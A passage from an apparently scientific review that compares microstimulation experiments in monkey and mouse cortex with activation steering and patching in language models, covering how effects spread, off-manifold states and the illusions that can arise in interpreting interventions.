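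| Current | Easily excited neuron ($K = 250$) | Typical neuron ($K = 1{,}300$) | Thin fiber ($K = 20{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µA | 200 µm | 88 µm | 22 µm |
| 20 µA | 283 µm | 124 µm | 32 µm |
| 80 µA | 566 µm | 248 µm | 63 µm |

The reach of a current is therefore an average over neurons. At 10 µA, some neurons inside the 88-micrometer sphere do not fire, and some outside it do.

### Neurons far from the tip

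The law also doesn't specify which part of the neuron the current has to reach. An axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's spikes to other neurons, can be millimeters long. Current can start a spike anywhere along it, and the spike travels forward to the axon's endings and backward to the cell body.

In 2009, Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and Clay Reid used two-photon calcium imaging, a microscope technique that shows which neurons are active, to locate the neurons that electrical stimulation activated. Even weak currents activated sparse, scattered neurons, some of them millimeters from the electrode. The researchers concluded that the current had probably excited axons in a region only tens of micrometers across, and that the active neurons were the ones those axons belonged to.

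Histed's account seemed to contradict the classical picture, Stoney's law, in which a stronger current activates neurons in a larger sphere. *Stoney vs Histed* (Kumaravelu, Sombeck and colleagues, 2022) simulated a column of cortex containing neurons with realistic shapes and found that both accounts could be right. At every current tested, most of the active cells fired because a spike had traveled back from the axon. The current never directly excited a cell body or a dendrite (a branch that receives a neuron's input). As the current increased, spikes started in a larger volume, as Stoney's law predicts. The volume containing the active cell bodies stayed about the same size, but a larger share of the cells in it fired, as Histed's account predicts.

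Suppose a weak current excites every axon in a small ball around the tip, and these axons belong to 2% of the cells in a region 1 mm across. A stronger current excites the axons in a larger ball, which belong to 15% of the cells in the same region. The active cells are now denser, but they still span the same 1 mm. If this happens in MT, the loss of directional bias at 80 µA may come partly from recruiting more cells throughout the region, and not only from reaching the next column.

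The simulation covered a single column and so could not show activity in other areas. Its conclusion about volume also conflicts with some measurements. In anesthetized mice, Wu and colleagues found that a current of about 10 µA was enough to activate neurons within 100 micrometers of the electrode, while neurons 800 micrometers away needed about 80 µA, so stronger currents did activate cells over a wider area. *Extracellular Neural Microstimulation May Activate Much Larger Regions than Expected by Simulations* reports average thresholds over distances from 20 micrometers to 3 mm. If Stoney's law held throughout, each set of measurements would give the same $K$ at every distance:

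| Measurements | Distance | Current needed | $K$ implied by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.1 mm | 10 µA | 1,000 µA/mm² |
| | 0.8 mm | 80 µA | 125 µA/mm² |
| *Extracellular Neural Microstimulation May Activate Much Larger Regions than Expected by Simulations* | 0.02 mm | 20 µA | 50,000 µA/mm² |
| | 3 mm | 650 µA | 72 µA/mm² |

In both sets, distant neurons fired at much lower currents than the law predicts from the thresholds of nearby ones. Several earlier studies had confirmed the law over a few hundred micrometers, but one that covered longer distances found that the threshold rose in proportion to distance rather than to its square. The law is therefore a reasonable guide only close to the electrode.

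Some of the distant neurons in the mice probably fired because other neurons excited them. Wu and colleagues stimulated for ten seconds at a time, long enough for activity to pass from cell to cell. Distant neurons were also more likely to respond only at the start of the stimulation, whereas many neurons near the electrode kept responding throughout. Above 60 µA, the strongest responses were 200 to 300 micrometers from the electrode.

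Changing the shape of the electric field may not solve the problem. *Two-Photon Imaging of Electrical Microstimulation-Induced Neuronal Activity Patterns in Mouse V1*, a conference poster, describes an attempt to steer current between two electrodes in the visual cortex of mice. Steering did not separate the activity around one electrode from that around the other, and mainly reduced activation.

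### Recordings in awake monkeys

The most relevant evidence for decision experiments comes from awake monkeys, because mice and cats have smaller brains and anesthesia changes how activity spreads. Yun and colleagues stimulated motor cortex through one electrode of an array and recorded from the others, which were at least 400 micrometers away. They mostly used 15 µA, which reaches 107 micrometers by the classical estimate, but the current evoked spikes across the whole array, in neurons up to several millimeters away.

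Neurons less than 1 mm from the stimulated electrode were more likely to spike, and spiked sooner, than those farther away. Inhibition didn't follow this pattern and lasted about as long in distant neurons as in near ones. *Mapping Horizontal Spread of Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex* (Hao, Riehle and Brochier, 2016) used the same approach in two monkeys and also found that inhibition typically outlasted the first burst of spikes. The area around a site may therefore be mostly quieter than usual for much of the time that the current is on.

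Activity also spreads between areas. Ruszala and colleagues worked with two monkeys that had learned to treat current in somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, as an instruction. Each monkey had four small arrays of electrodes there, and stimulation through each array was the signal for a different hand movement. The researchers recorded from two areas that help to control movement, and looked for changes in firing within a few milliseconds of each pulse:

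| Share of recorded units affected by at least one array | Monkey L | Monkey X |
|---|---|---|
| Primary motor cortex | 87% | 78% |
| Premotor cortex | 62% | 88% |

A unit is a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals could not be separated. In monkey L, 34% of the units in primary motor cortex responded to all four arrays, so even widely separated sites in somatosensory cortex influenced the same units. Across both monkeys and both areas, there were 239 decreases in firing and 90 increases.

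These percentages are higher than a single electrode would give, because the researchers stimulated through several electrodes at once and counted a unit if any array affected it. For individual array-unit pairs, the rates were 56% and 41% in primary motor cortex and 27% and 35% in premotor cortex. Most of the increases were also small, at less than one extra spike for every 20 pulses. But at about 100 pulses per second, even a small increase can add several spikes per second, roughly what 10% motion coherence adds in an average MT neuron.

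The effect matters for people with paralysis who use brain implants. An implant may stimulate somatosensory cortex to provide a sense of touch while it decodes intended movements from motor cortex. If the stimulation changes firing in motor cortex, the implant may decode these movements incorrectly.

Brain scans show spread on a larger scale but cannot show its route. In *Connectivity of the Primate Superior Colliculus*, researchers scanned monkeys' brains while stimulating a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. Signals changed in many connected areas of cortex and in parts of the thalamus, which relays activity between the midbrain and the cortex. The current may have sent spikes forward through the thalamus to the cortex, or backward along the fibers that the cortex sends to the midbrain. LIP sends such fibers, so a change in eye movements after midbrain stimulation could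 in principle involve LIP too.

### Predicting where the effects will appear

If the spread depends on connections, we might be able to predict which sites stimulation will affect from recordings made without it. Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, tested this in two monkeys, using 96-electrode arrays that each covered a 4 mm square of prefrontal cortex. They first recorded activity while the monkeys rested in the dark. They then stimulated one electrode at a time with 15 µA for 120 ms and compared the spikes at all the other electrodes before and after each stimulation.

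The effects generally weakened with distance, but some distant electrodes responded strongly, and these differed depending on which electrode was stimulated.

To predict the effects of stimulation, the researchers assumed that if activity at electrode A drives activity at electrode B, then B's recent history contains information about A's. They took short stretches of B's resting activity, found other moments when B had behaved similarly, and used A's activity at those moments to estimate what A was doing during the original stretches. When they could reconstruct A well from B, they predicted that stimulating A would affect B. B may not be as easy to reconstruct from A, so the method gives each link a direction.

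In both monkeys, pairs of electrodes with a significant stimulation effect had stronger links at rest. This remained true after the researchers removed the part of each measure that distance could explain. They also tried five more common methods, including Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves a forecast of another. None of the five captured both the decline with distance and which electrodes responded.

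The method could help researchers choose sites in areas where tuning is too complicated to guide the choice. But it predicts only changes in neural activity, and only within the few millimeters the array covers. A site with strong effects on its neighbors might still have no effect on a decision. The researchers measured both the links and the effects at rest, and the links could change when the monkey starts a task.

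### How stimulation in MT can still be specific

Moving an electrode 100 micrometers in MT can abolish its effect on choices, and two sites 250 micrometers apart can have opposite effects. This is surprising, given that 15 µA can evoke spikes millimeters away. One likely reason is that long-range fibers in visual cortex tend to link columns with similar preferences, so stimulating an "up" column would mostly excite other "up" columns. Moving the tip into a "down" column would excite different fibers and different distant cells.

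Even spread to unrelated neurons may have little effect on the decision, because their contributions tend to cancel. Suppose current excites 100 neurons near the electrode tip that all prefer upward motion, and 400 distant ones, and that each active neuron adds one unit of evidence for its preferred direction. If the distant neurons are equally likely to prefer up or down, their total will usually be within about 20 units of zero, leaving most of the 100 units for "up". If 60% of them prefer up, they add 80 units and nearly double the effect. In either case, a monkey's choices would shift toward "up", and a researcher who saw only the choices might conclude that the current had stayed near the tip.

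The task also limits how much of the spread experimenters can detect. If a monkey can report only "up" or "down", its answers can't show whether the current also changed the apparent depth, color or position of the dots. DeAngelis and Newsome could see the current's effect on monkey T's depth judgments only because they had also trained the monkey on a depth task.

### Down the layers of a model

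In a language model, a researcher can follow the spread exactly by running the same prompt with and without steering and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Let $f_k$ be what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, and let primes mark the steered run. If the researcher adds $\alpha v$ after layer $\ell$ at one token, the change at that token by layer $L$ is

$$h'_L - h_L = \alpha v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big[f_k(h'_{k-1}) - f_k(h_{k-1})\big]$$

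The first term is the original push, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The sum is everything later layers do differently because of that push. They may amplify it, cancel it, or turn it into something else, such as a choice of rhyme.

A vector added at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL passes through about 42 more layers, which together contain 1,050 attention heads and 42 feed-forward networks. Each of these can respond to the changed residual stream and add its own change to it.

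The original push shrinks relative to the residual stream. At 4.5% growth per layer, GPT-2-XL's residual stream becomes about 6.4 times as long over those 42 layers. If no later layer responded to the push, its relative strength would fall from 0.20 at layer 6 to 0.03 at the end. So when early steering has a large effect on the output, later layers have probably produced much of that effect by responding to the push.

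### Across tokens

Attention carries a change to later tokens, so steering an earlier token can spread the change further. In a 32-layer model with a 10-token prompt, steering the fourth token after layer 15 can change 17 layers at 7 positions, or 119 of the 320 combinations of layer and token. Steering the tenth token after the same layer can change only 17 combinations before the model generates its first token.

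A steered token can also change how much later tokens draw on the rest of the text. An attention head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. With 20 tokens and equal scores, each gets 5%. If steering raises one token's score by 2, that token's weight rises to

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 19} = 28\%$$

and the weight of each of the others falls to 3.8%. The head now passes on less information from 19 tokens that the researcher never touched. Steering can thus make a model neglect part of a prompt without changing how the model represents that part.

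### Across concepts

Steering can affect other concepts even at the steered layer and token, because their directions in the activations overlap. Suppose later layers read one concept along $v$ and another along $u$, both of length one. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the reading of the second concept by

$$(h + \alpha v)^\top u - h^\top u = \alpha\, v^\top u$$

The dot product $v^\top u$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. If $v$ represents politeness, $u$ represents formality, and their dot product is 0.3, then steering toward politeness with $\alpha = 10$ also moves the activation by 3 toward formality.

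Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.025 for the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL's residual stream. Pushing an activation by 10 along one of them would move it by only about 0.25 along the other. The overlap with any one unrelated concept is therefore small, but a model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions can't keep all their directions at right angles, and related concepts often overlap much more than random directions do.

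A researcher can remove a known overlap by steering with $v - (v^\top u)\,u$. In the example, this leaves formality unchanged and keeps 91% of the push toward politeness. It works only if $u$ is the direction that later layers use, and a probe may find a different one. To measure a side effect on behavior more directly, the researcher can replace $u$ in $v^\top u$ with the gradient of another answer's log-odds.

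A dot product of zero doesn't guarantee that steering leaves a concept alone. Once the model rescales the residual stream, a large push in one direction shrinks everything else. If $v$ is at right angles to the activation and to $u$, rescaling multiplies the reading along $u$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\alpha/|h|)^2}}$$

The loss is 2% at a relative strength of 0.2, 29% at 1, and 76% at 4. Every concept at right angles to $v$ loses the same share, so strong steering can damage abilities unrelated to the steering vector.

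*Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination* measures the overlap between two stimulation patterns as the volume both activate divided by the volume either activates, and compares it with how well rats can tell the patterns apart. The classical estimate treats each activated volume as a sphere. For two MT sites 250 micrometers apart, it gives an overlap of 0 at 10 µA and 0.18 at 80 µA. Overlap in the brain therefore grows with the strength of the stimulation, while its rough counterpart in a model, the angle between two directions, stays the same at any strength. The spherical estimate may understate the overlap in the brain, since two electrodes can excite different parts of the same axon.

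### Can finer steering avoid the side effects?

Changing fewer numbers is one way to limit these side effects. Feng and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions in Llama-2-7B-chat. They steered individual entries in the 128-entry output of one attention head in layer 27, instead of steering the whole head.

Without steering, the model answered 70.5% of the questions correctly. Steering the whole head raised this to 71.6% with ITI and 73.7% with SADI, another method for steering blocks of activations. Steering a single entry raised accuracy for some entries and lowered it for others. The best single entry raised it to 74.5%, and steering four helpful entries together raised it further. Adding two harmful entries to those four lowered accuracy. A vector for the whole head evidently combines helpful and harmful changes.

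The best single entry beats SADI by only 0.8 points, and the researchers tried 32 entries, so some of that lead may be luck. The gain might also come from a bias toward one answer. In one example where the correct answer was "yes", steering this entry made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If steering did this on every question, accuracy would still improve as long as the unsteered model said "no" too often. Separate results for questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no" would show whether the model had become better at telling them apart.

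Feng and colleagues turned the idea into a method called AUSteer. It compares each entry's activation on pairs of good and bad responses, and counts how often the good response has the higher value. An entry that is higher for good responses in 95% of pairs, or in only 5%, gets a high score. The method then takes up to 100 of the best entries from anywhere in the model and scales each one up or down by a percentage that depends on its score. These are the average accuracies on five tests of common sense and mathematics:

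| Model | No steering | SADI | AUSteer on attention | AUSteer on feed-forward networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56.0% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.2% | 82.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

The choice of entries matters, because scaling randomly chosen entries in Gemma gave only 79.1%. But part of AUSteer's advantage comes from how it changes the entries. Adding a fixed amount to each entry instead of scaling it lowered Gemma's average from 84.0% to 82.1%, closer to the 81.2% of ITI, which adds fixed vectors to whole heads.

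Changing fewer entries also doesn't confine the effect to fewer places. The 128 entries of a head pass through a matrix $W$ before they join the residual stream, and the result is a sum over its columns:

$$y = Wx = \sum_i x_i W_{:,i}$$

Changing one entry $x_i$ therefore adds a multiple of the whole column $W_{:,i}$, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B. For the next layer, this is equivalent to ordinary steering with $W_{:,i}$ as the steering vector, which can overlap with other concepts like any other vector. The method's benefit comes from using better directions rather than from keeping the change local.

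### A local intervention and a local function

Because effects spread in all these ways, changing a behavior by intervening at a site shows only that the site can influence the behavior, which may be computed elsewhere. If current in somatosensory cortex altered a monkey's grip, for instance, the cause could be a changed sense of touch or the inhibition that Ruszala and colleagues recorded in motor cortex. Similarly, steering a model toward verse at layer 20 doesn't show that layer 20 produces the verse, because later layers may determine the rhymes and line breaks.

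Separating these possibilities requires a second intervention. In a brain, the ideal test would stimulate one area while holding another at exactly the activity it would have had without the current. No available method can do this. Researchers can silence the second area, but that also removes whatever it normally contributes to the behavior.

In a model, a researcher can add $\alpha v$ to the residual stream and hold the outputs of all later components at their values from the unsteered run, so that only the direct effect of $\alpha v$ reaches the output. Suppose steering normally raises the log-odds of an answer by 3.0, but by only 0.4 with the later components held fixed. Most of the effect then depends on how those components respond, and the researcher can let them respond a few at a time to find out which ones matter. The fixed run is artificial, however, because it combines a steered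 residual stream with component outputs computed from an unsteered one.

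## Does an intervention produce a state the system could reach by itself?

Steering an early layer while holding later components at their unsteered values creates a combination of activations that no prompt would produce. Ordinary steering and microstimulation can also create states that the model or brain wouldn't reach by itself, though less obviously. This is a problem for researchers who want to know how a system normally works, because its response to an artificial state may depend on mechanisms it doesn't normally use.

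### On and off the manifold

Jazayeri and Afraz represent the activity of a group of neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron's firing rate. During a task, the activity reaches only a small part of this space, which they call the intrinsic manifold, because the neurons' inputs and connections rule out most combinations of firing rates. A perturbation is on-manifold if it moves the activity to another point on the manifold, and off-manifold if it moves the activity to a point it would not otherwise reach during the task.

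They compare staying on the manifold to turning a cogwheel in a clock. A cogwheel's atoms always move together, so someone who wants to learn what the wheel does should turn the whole wheel instead of pushing its atoms in separate directions.

A perturbation can look natural for the neurons an experimenter records and still be off-manifold. Jazayeri and Afraz illustrate this with three neurons whose natural activity forms a curved surface in three dimensions. A simpler version with invented numbers makes the same point. Suppose neurons 2 and 3 can each fire at anywhere from 0 to 40 spikes per second, and neuron 1 always fires at the sum of their rates. An experimenter then raises the rate of neuron 2 and nothing else changes:

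| Spikes per second | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the perturbation | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| After the perturbation | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Natural state with the same rates in neurons 2 and 3 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The perturbation is off-manifold for the three neurons together but on-manifold for neurons 2 and 3, so someone who recorded only those two would see an ordinary pair of firing rates.

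Jazayeri and Afraz argue that whenever an experimenter perturbs only part of a brain, setting the activity of those neurons independently breaks their usual relation to the other neurons. A perturbation can therefore at best be natural for the neurons under study, and the mismatch with the rest of the brain matters only if it affects the behavior.

MT is a favorable place to try because neurons in one column tend to fire more or less together. The column's manifold is therefore close to a line, and a current that excites the whole column moves its activity roughly along that line. The match is only approximate, since the current also excites scattered distant cells and inhibits others. In areas without such columns, a perturbation in an arbitrary direction will mostly point away from the manifold. If the natural activity of 1,000 neurons varies along only 10 dimensions, a random perturbation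 has about $\sqrt{10/1000} = 10\%$ of its length within those dimensions.

### Confidence during stimulation in MT

In 2014, Fetsch and colleagues tested how closely stimulation resembles real motion by measuring monkeys' confidence as well as their choices. After the dots disappeared, the monkeys sometimes had a third option, a "sure bet" that gave a smaller but guaranteed reward. They took it more often when the motion was weak or brief. If the current had created activity unlike anything motion produces, the monkeys might have become unsure of what they had seen and taken the sure bet more often on trials with current.

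The researchers applied 5 to 10 µA at 63 sites in MT and the neighboring area MST in two monkeys. Over 53,134 trials, the monkeys took the sure bet slightly less often with current than without it. Current made the sure bet less frequent when the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction, as stronger motion would, and more frequent when the dots moved in the opposite direction, as weaker motion would. It therefore shifted the whole curve relating sure bets to coherence, and across sites the size of this shift correlated at 0.87 with the shift in the psychometric function.

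The researchers also fitted a diffusion model in which the monkey takes the sure bet whenever its log-odds of being correct are below a fixed threshold. They kept the threshold the same with and without current, and estimated the current's effect only from the sure bets. The model then predicted the monkeys' direction choices on trials with current. In the fitted model, the current acted like 11.2% added coherence plus some extra noise.

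Two control experiments make this result more convincing. In 42 sessions, the researchers added coherence to the dots instead of applying current, and choices and sure bets shifted in much the same way. The main difference was that current added more noise. The fitted variance of the evidence, normally 1, rose by 0.24 with current and by 0.04 with added motion. At eight sites, the researchers also tried 75 µA, which made the monkeys less sensitive to motion and raised the share of sure bets from 45% to 49%, so the monkeys could express lower confidence when stimulation disrupted their judgment.

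Together with the reaction times in MT, these results show that spikes from a weak current affect the decision process much as spikes from moving dots do. But choices, reaction times and confidence all depend on the same accumulated evidence, so they show only that the current affects that evidence in a nearly natural way. The rest of the brain may not be in a natural state.

### Learning to detect the current

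Stimulation without a matching visual stimulus, by contrast, can produce unfamiliar sensations. Cicmil and Krug note that some people who saw spots of light during stimulation of primary visual cortex described the colors as "from another world". Jazayeri and Afraz take such sensations as evidence that the stimulation is off-manifold. Strong stimulation of this area can still make an animal look toward the corresponding place in the visual field, so an unnatural pattern of activity can drive behavior.

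Monkeys can detect a strong current in primary visual cortex with little training. They need thousands of trials to detect weak currents there, or to detect current reliably in later visual areas. After this training, Cicmil and Krug report, their detection thresholds are low in every area tested, from about 6 µA in primary visual cortex to 11 µA in inferior temporal cortex.

This may take so long because the current produces a pattern that later areas cannot easily use until their connections change. Or the monkey may notice something from the start but take a long time to learn that this strange sensation earns a reward. The monkeys' gradual improvement is evidence against a sudden realization, but it is compatible with slow learning of either kind.

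Amy Ni and John Maunsell's 2010 experiment, described at the start of this report, helps to distinguish natural from artificial activity patterns. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, a later modeling paper, reports that the current the monkeys needed to detect the stimulation fell from about 50 to 5 µA while their visual detection worsened. If the current had produced the same activity as a faint visual stimulus, practice at detecting one should have improved detection of the other. The trade-off suggests that the two patterns differ and that the brain could not become highly sensitive to both at once.

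Damage from repeated stimulation could also have made the monkeys worse at seeing, but it would not explain why visual retraining undid both changes. Ni and Maunsell did not measure the neurons' tuning before and after training, so the change could have been in primary visual cortex or in the areas that use its output.

The detection results are compatible with those from MT because the experimenters applied the current under different conditions. In many detection experiments, the monkey looked at an unchanging, empty background. In the confidence experiment, the dots were already driving the stimulated neurons when the current arrived. Cicmil and Krug suggest that combining the current with a visual stimulus may produce a more natural pattern of activity. A few extra spikes in an active column are a small change along a dimension that motion also changes, but the same spikes in an otherwise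 quiet area may not resemble the activity produced by anything the monkey has seen.

### Why patching can leave the manifold

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching individual units can create unnatural combinations, even though it inserts only activations that the model has produced. In their simplest case, the natural activity of two units fills a disc. Suppose the disc has a radius of 1 and its center at zero, and that one text gives the activation $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 1)$. Copying the first unit's value from the first text into the second gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc because it is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the center.

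Each value is ordinary by itself, as in the three-neuron example. Grant and colleagues showed that enough patches of this kind will produce a state outside almost any manifold. The exceptions are boxes whose sides run parallel to the axes, where every unit can vary independently of the others.

Copying the whole residual stream at one site avoids unnatural combinations within that site. But the surrounding tokens keep their activations from the original run, so the model's overall state may be one that no text produces.

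Grant and colleagues found this problem in practice with three methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to patch along. All three produced activations that were further from natural ones than separate sets of natural activations were from each other.

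An unnatural activation is not always misleading. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $u$ satisfies $Wu = 0$, then

$$W(h+u) = Wh + Wu = Wh$$

The layer produces the same result with or without $u$. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. The model may then give the expected answer through this unusual pathway, or its behavior may change only on inputs the researcher did not test. Whether a departure does harm also depends on what the researcher is claiming. Even if adding $u$ doesn't affect the result of the whole multiplication, it can change the contributions of individual units, which matters to a researcher studying those units.

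Grant and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training DAS with an extra penalty for producing activations far from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. But the penalty applies to both harmless and harmful divergence, so researchers can't use it to tell which kind has occurred.

### An illusion in subspace patching

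Two years earlier, Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a specific way for patching to succeed by an unnatural route. Their illustration is a network with three hidden units. The following version uses simple numbers. For an input $x$, the units have the values

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x$$

and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The first unit contains the input but has no connection to the output, while the second has a connection but is always zero.

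Suppose a researcher wants to change the output for $x = 1$ to the output for $x = 5$. The natural activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. The researcher patches only along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve $h_3$. The difference between the activations is $(4, 0, 4)$, and its part along $v$ is $(2, 2, 0)$. Adding this to the first activation gives $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

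The patch has exactly the desired effect because it transfers information about the input from the first unit to a second unit that is never active in normal operation. A researcher who sees this effect might wrongly conclude that the network normally uses direction $v$.

Makelov and colleagues recommend splitting the direction into a part that is connected to the output and a part that is not, then patching only the connected part. Here the connected part is $h_2$, which is zero for both inputs, so patching it changes nothing. If the full patch changes the output but patching the connected part alone does not, the result is probably an illusion. A researcher can also check whether activity along the connected part hardly varies across ordinary inputs. Other researchers have since disputed how often such illusions occur in practice.

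### Right answers by the wrong route

It is hard to measure how often interventions mislead in real models, because nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways responded only when activity in a later layer rose above its highest level on the test prompts, so the models behaved normally on those prompts. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them.

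The model was tested on two simple tasks. In one, it had to match a verb to its subject, as in "The keys near the cabinet are". In the other, it had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeded if it switched the model to the other answer.

One test is to measure how far an altered activation lies from the nearest natural one. The researchers scored this test by how often it gave a larger distance to a success that depended on a hidden pathway than to one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task it did worse than guessing, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, because successes that depended on a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations. On the verb task it never scored above 0.62. Distance can mislead because a small change can trigger a hidden pathway, and a large one may lie mostly in directions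 that have little effect on later layers.

Liu and Chen did better by checking what happened after the intervention. They ran the model again while keeping each neuron's activation in the later feed-forward networks within its range on natural prompts with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for the answer disappeared, the intervention had probably relied on unnatural activity. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. Some of that success is unsurprising, because applying the test to the simplest pathways is nearly the same as switching them off.

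The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural. Checking combinations of neurons helped in most of these cases, but not reliably.

Interventions trained to produce a particular answer may be especially likely to use hidden pathways, because the training rewards the answer whichever pathway produces it. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with pathways that visibly affected individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways.

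Unmodified models gave much less cause for concern. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons being outside their usual ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on the verb task under one version of DAS. That version could not use the directions that normally carry most of the information, so it had to use others. These figures could miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unnatural.

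### Does steering recreate a natural activation?

Steering vectors often come from activations on texts that show the desired behavior, so adding one might put the model into the state it would have reached on such a text. Shih and colleagues tested this with steering vectors for changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and for translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B.

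Each prompt contained ten examples and a final question. In the correct version, "dog" might go with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". In the shuffled version, the same answers appeared with the wrong words, so the examples no longer showed the task. The researchers found attention heads whose output helped the model do the task, averaged that output over 45 correct prompts, and added a multiple of the average to the last token of shuffled prompts. They chose one layer and strength for each model in advance, then tested every intervention on 64 new prompts per model.

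They measured how much each intervention increased the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one. For comparison, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts in both settings, and its average gain counts as 100%:

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
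|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Correct-prompt activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at its chosen strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural difference for that prompt, scaled up to the steering vector's length | 61% | −10% |
| Steering vector for another task, at the same length | 67% | −3% |
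| Random direction, at the same length | 18% | −32% |

The natural difference is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts at the chosen layer. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, about 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference.

Steering worked because it was much larger than any change the model normally makes at that layer, not because it recreated the natural activation there. The second and fourth rows show that inserting the natural activation had almost no effect, and that the steering vector also had almost no effect at a natural size. The steering vector's effect at that size is about what we would expect if the effect were proportional to strength, since 54% divided by 77 is 0.7%.

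Length alone does not fully explain the results in Llama, where only the vector for the right task had a clear positive effect at that length. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the past-tense vector's success is weak evidence that its direction has anything to do with the past tense. Shih and colleagues tested only one task in each model, so this difference may come from the tasks or layers rather than the models.

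The natural activation might be so ineffective here because it was patched in at too early a layer. Shih and colleagues added the steering vectors after layers 7 and 8, but the attention heads that supplied them are in later layers, so the correct prompt's last token could not yet contain those heads' output at the chosen layer. Patching at a later layer might have worked much better. The steering vector might also act mainly on the layers that normally use these heads' output, although the researchers multiplied the average output by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama.

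Another test fits this possibility. The researchers added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping any other changes it had caused in between. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a task representation of its own, the effect should have survived the subtraction. For all 14 vectors tested, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The model therefore still depended on the added vector itself many layers after the intervention.

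### Controlling a model and explaining it

The bit-flipping experiment by Shih and colleagues, described at the start of this report, gave much stronger evidence about what a model computes. The edit was the average difference between activations for the two values of the bit, so its size was natural. Inserting an activation from a real example with the opposite bit worked just as well. The researchers also tried ordinary steering on one of these models, which gave the intended next step on 64% of test items, compared with 80% for the bit edit. But the steering change was more than twice as large, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that the bit edit used. Two interventions can have similar effects on the output while changing the activations in very different ways.

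Shih and colleagues distinguish three conclusions that an intervention might support:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The intervention changes the output directly | The answer changes when the researcher intervenes at the very end of the model |
| Later computation responds to the intervention | Behavior changes when the researcher intervenes before later layers |
| The model computes from the edited value | After the edit, each possible next operation gives the result that the new value predicts |

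The steering vectors for past tense and Spanish support the second conclusion, and the bit edit supports the third. Steering is enough for someone who only wants to control the output. A vector that reliably makes a model answer in Spanish, while keeping its answers fluent and accurate, is useful whether or not the model normally translates that way. Similarly, an artificial spot of light from an electrical implant can be useful to a blind person even if no natural scene would produce the same neural activity.

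To explain how the model normally translates, a researcher has to show that ordinary prompts produce the relevant activation and that later layers use it the same way without an intervention. Steering with a vector tens of times longer than the natural change cannot establish either point, even if it works well.

Unnatural states can still cause problems when the goal is to control a model. Steering that activates a hidden pathway may work on every prompt in a test set but have a different effect on other prompts. A researcher who plans to use a large steering vector therefore needs to test it on a wide range of prompts, including ones unrelated to the intended behavior.

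## What else could explain a change in behavior?

An intervention can change behavior for reasons unrelated to the property a researcher meant to change. Stimulating MT, for instance, might make one target more attractive without changing the motion the monkey sees. A steering vector for honesty might lead a model to pick the honest option because it is option A, not because of its content.

### A bias toward one answer

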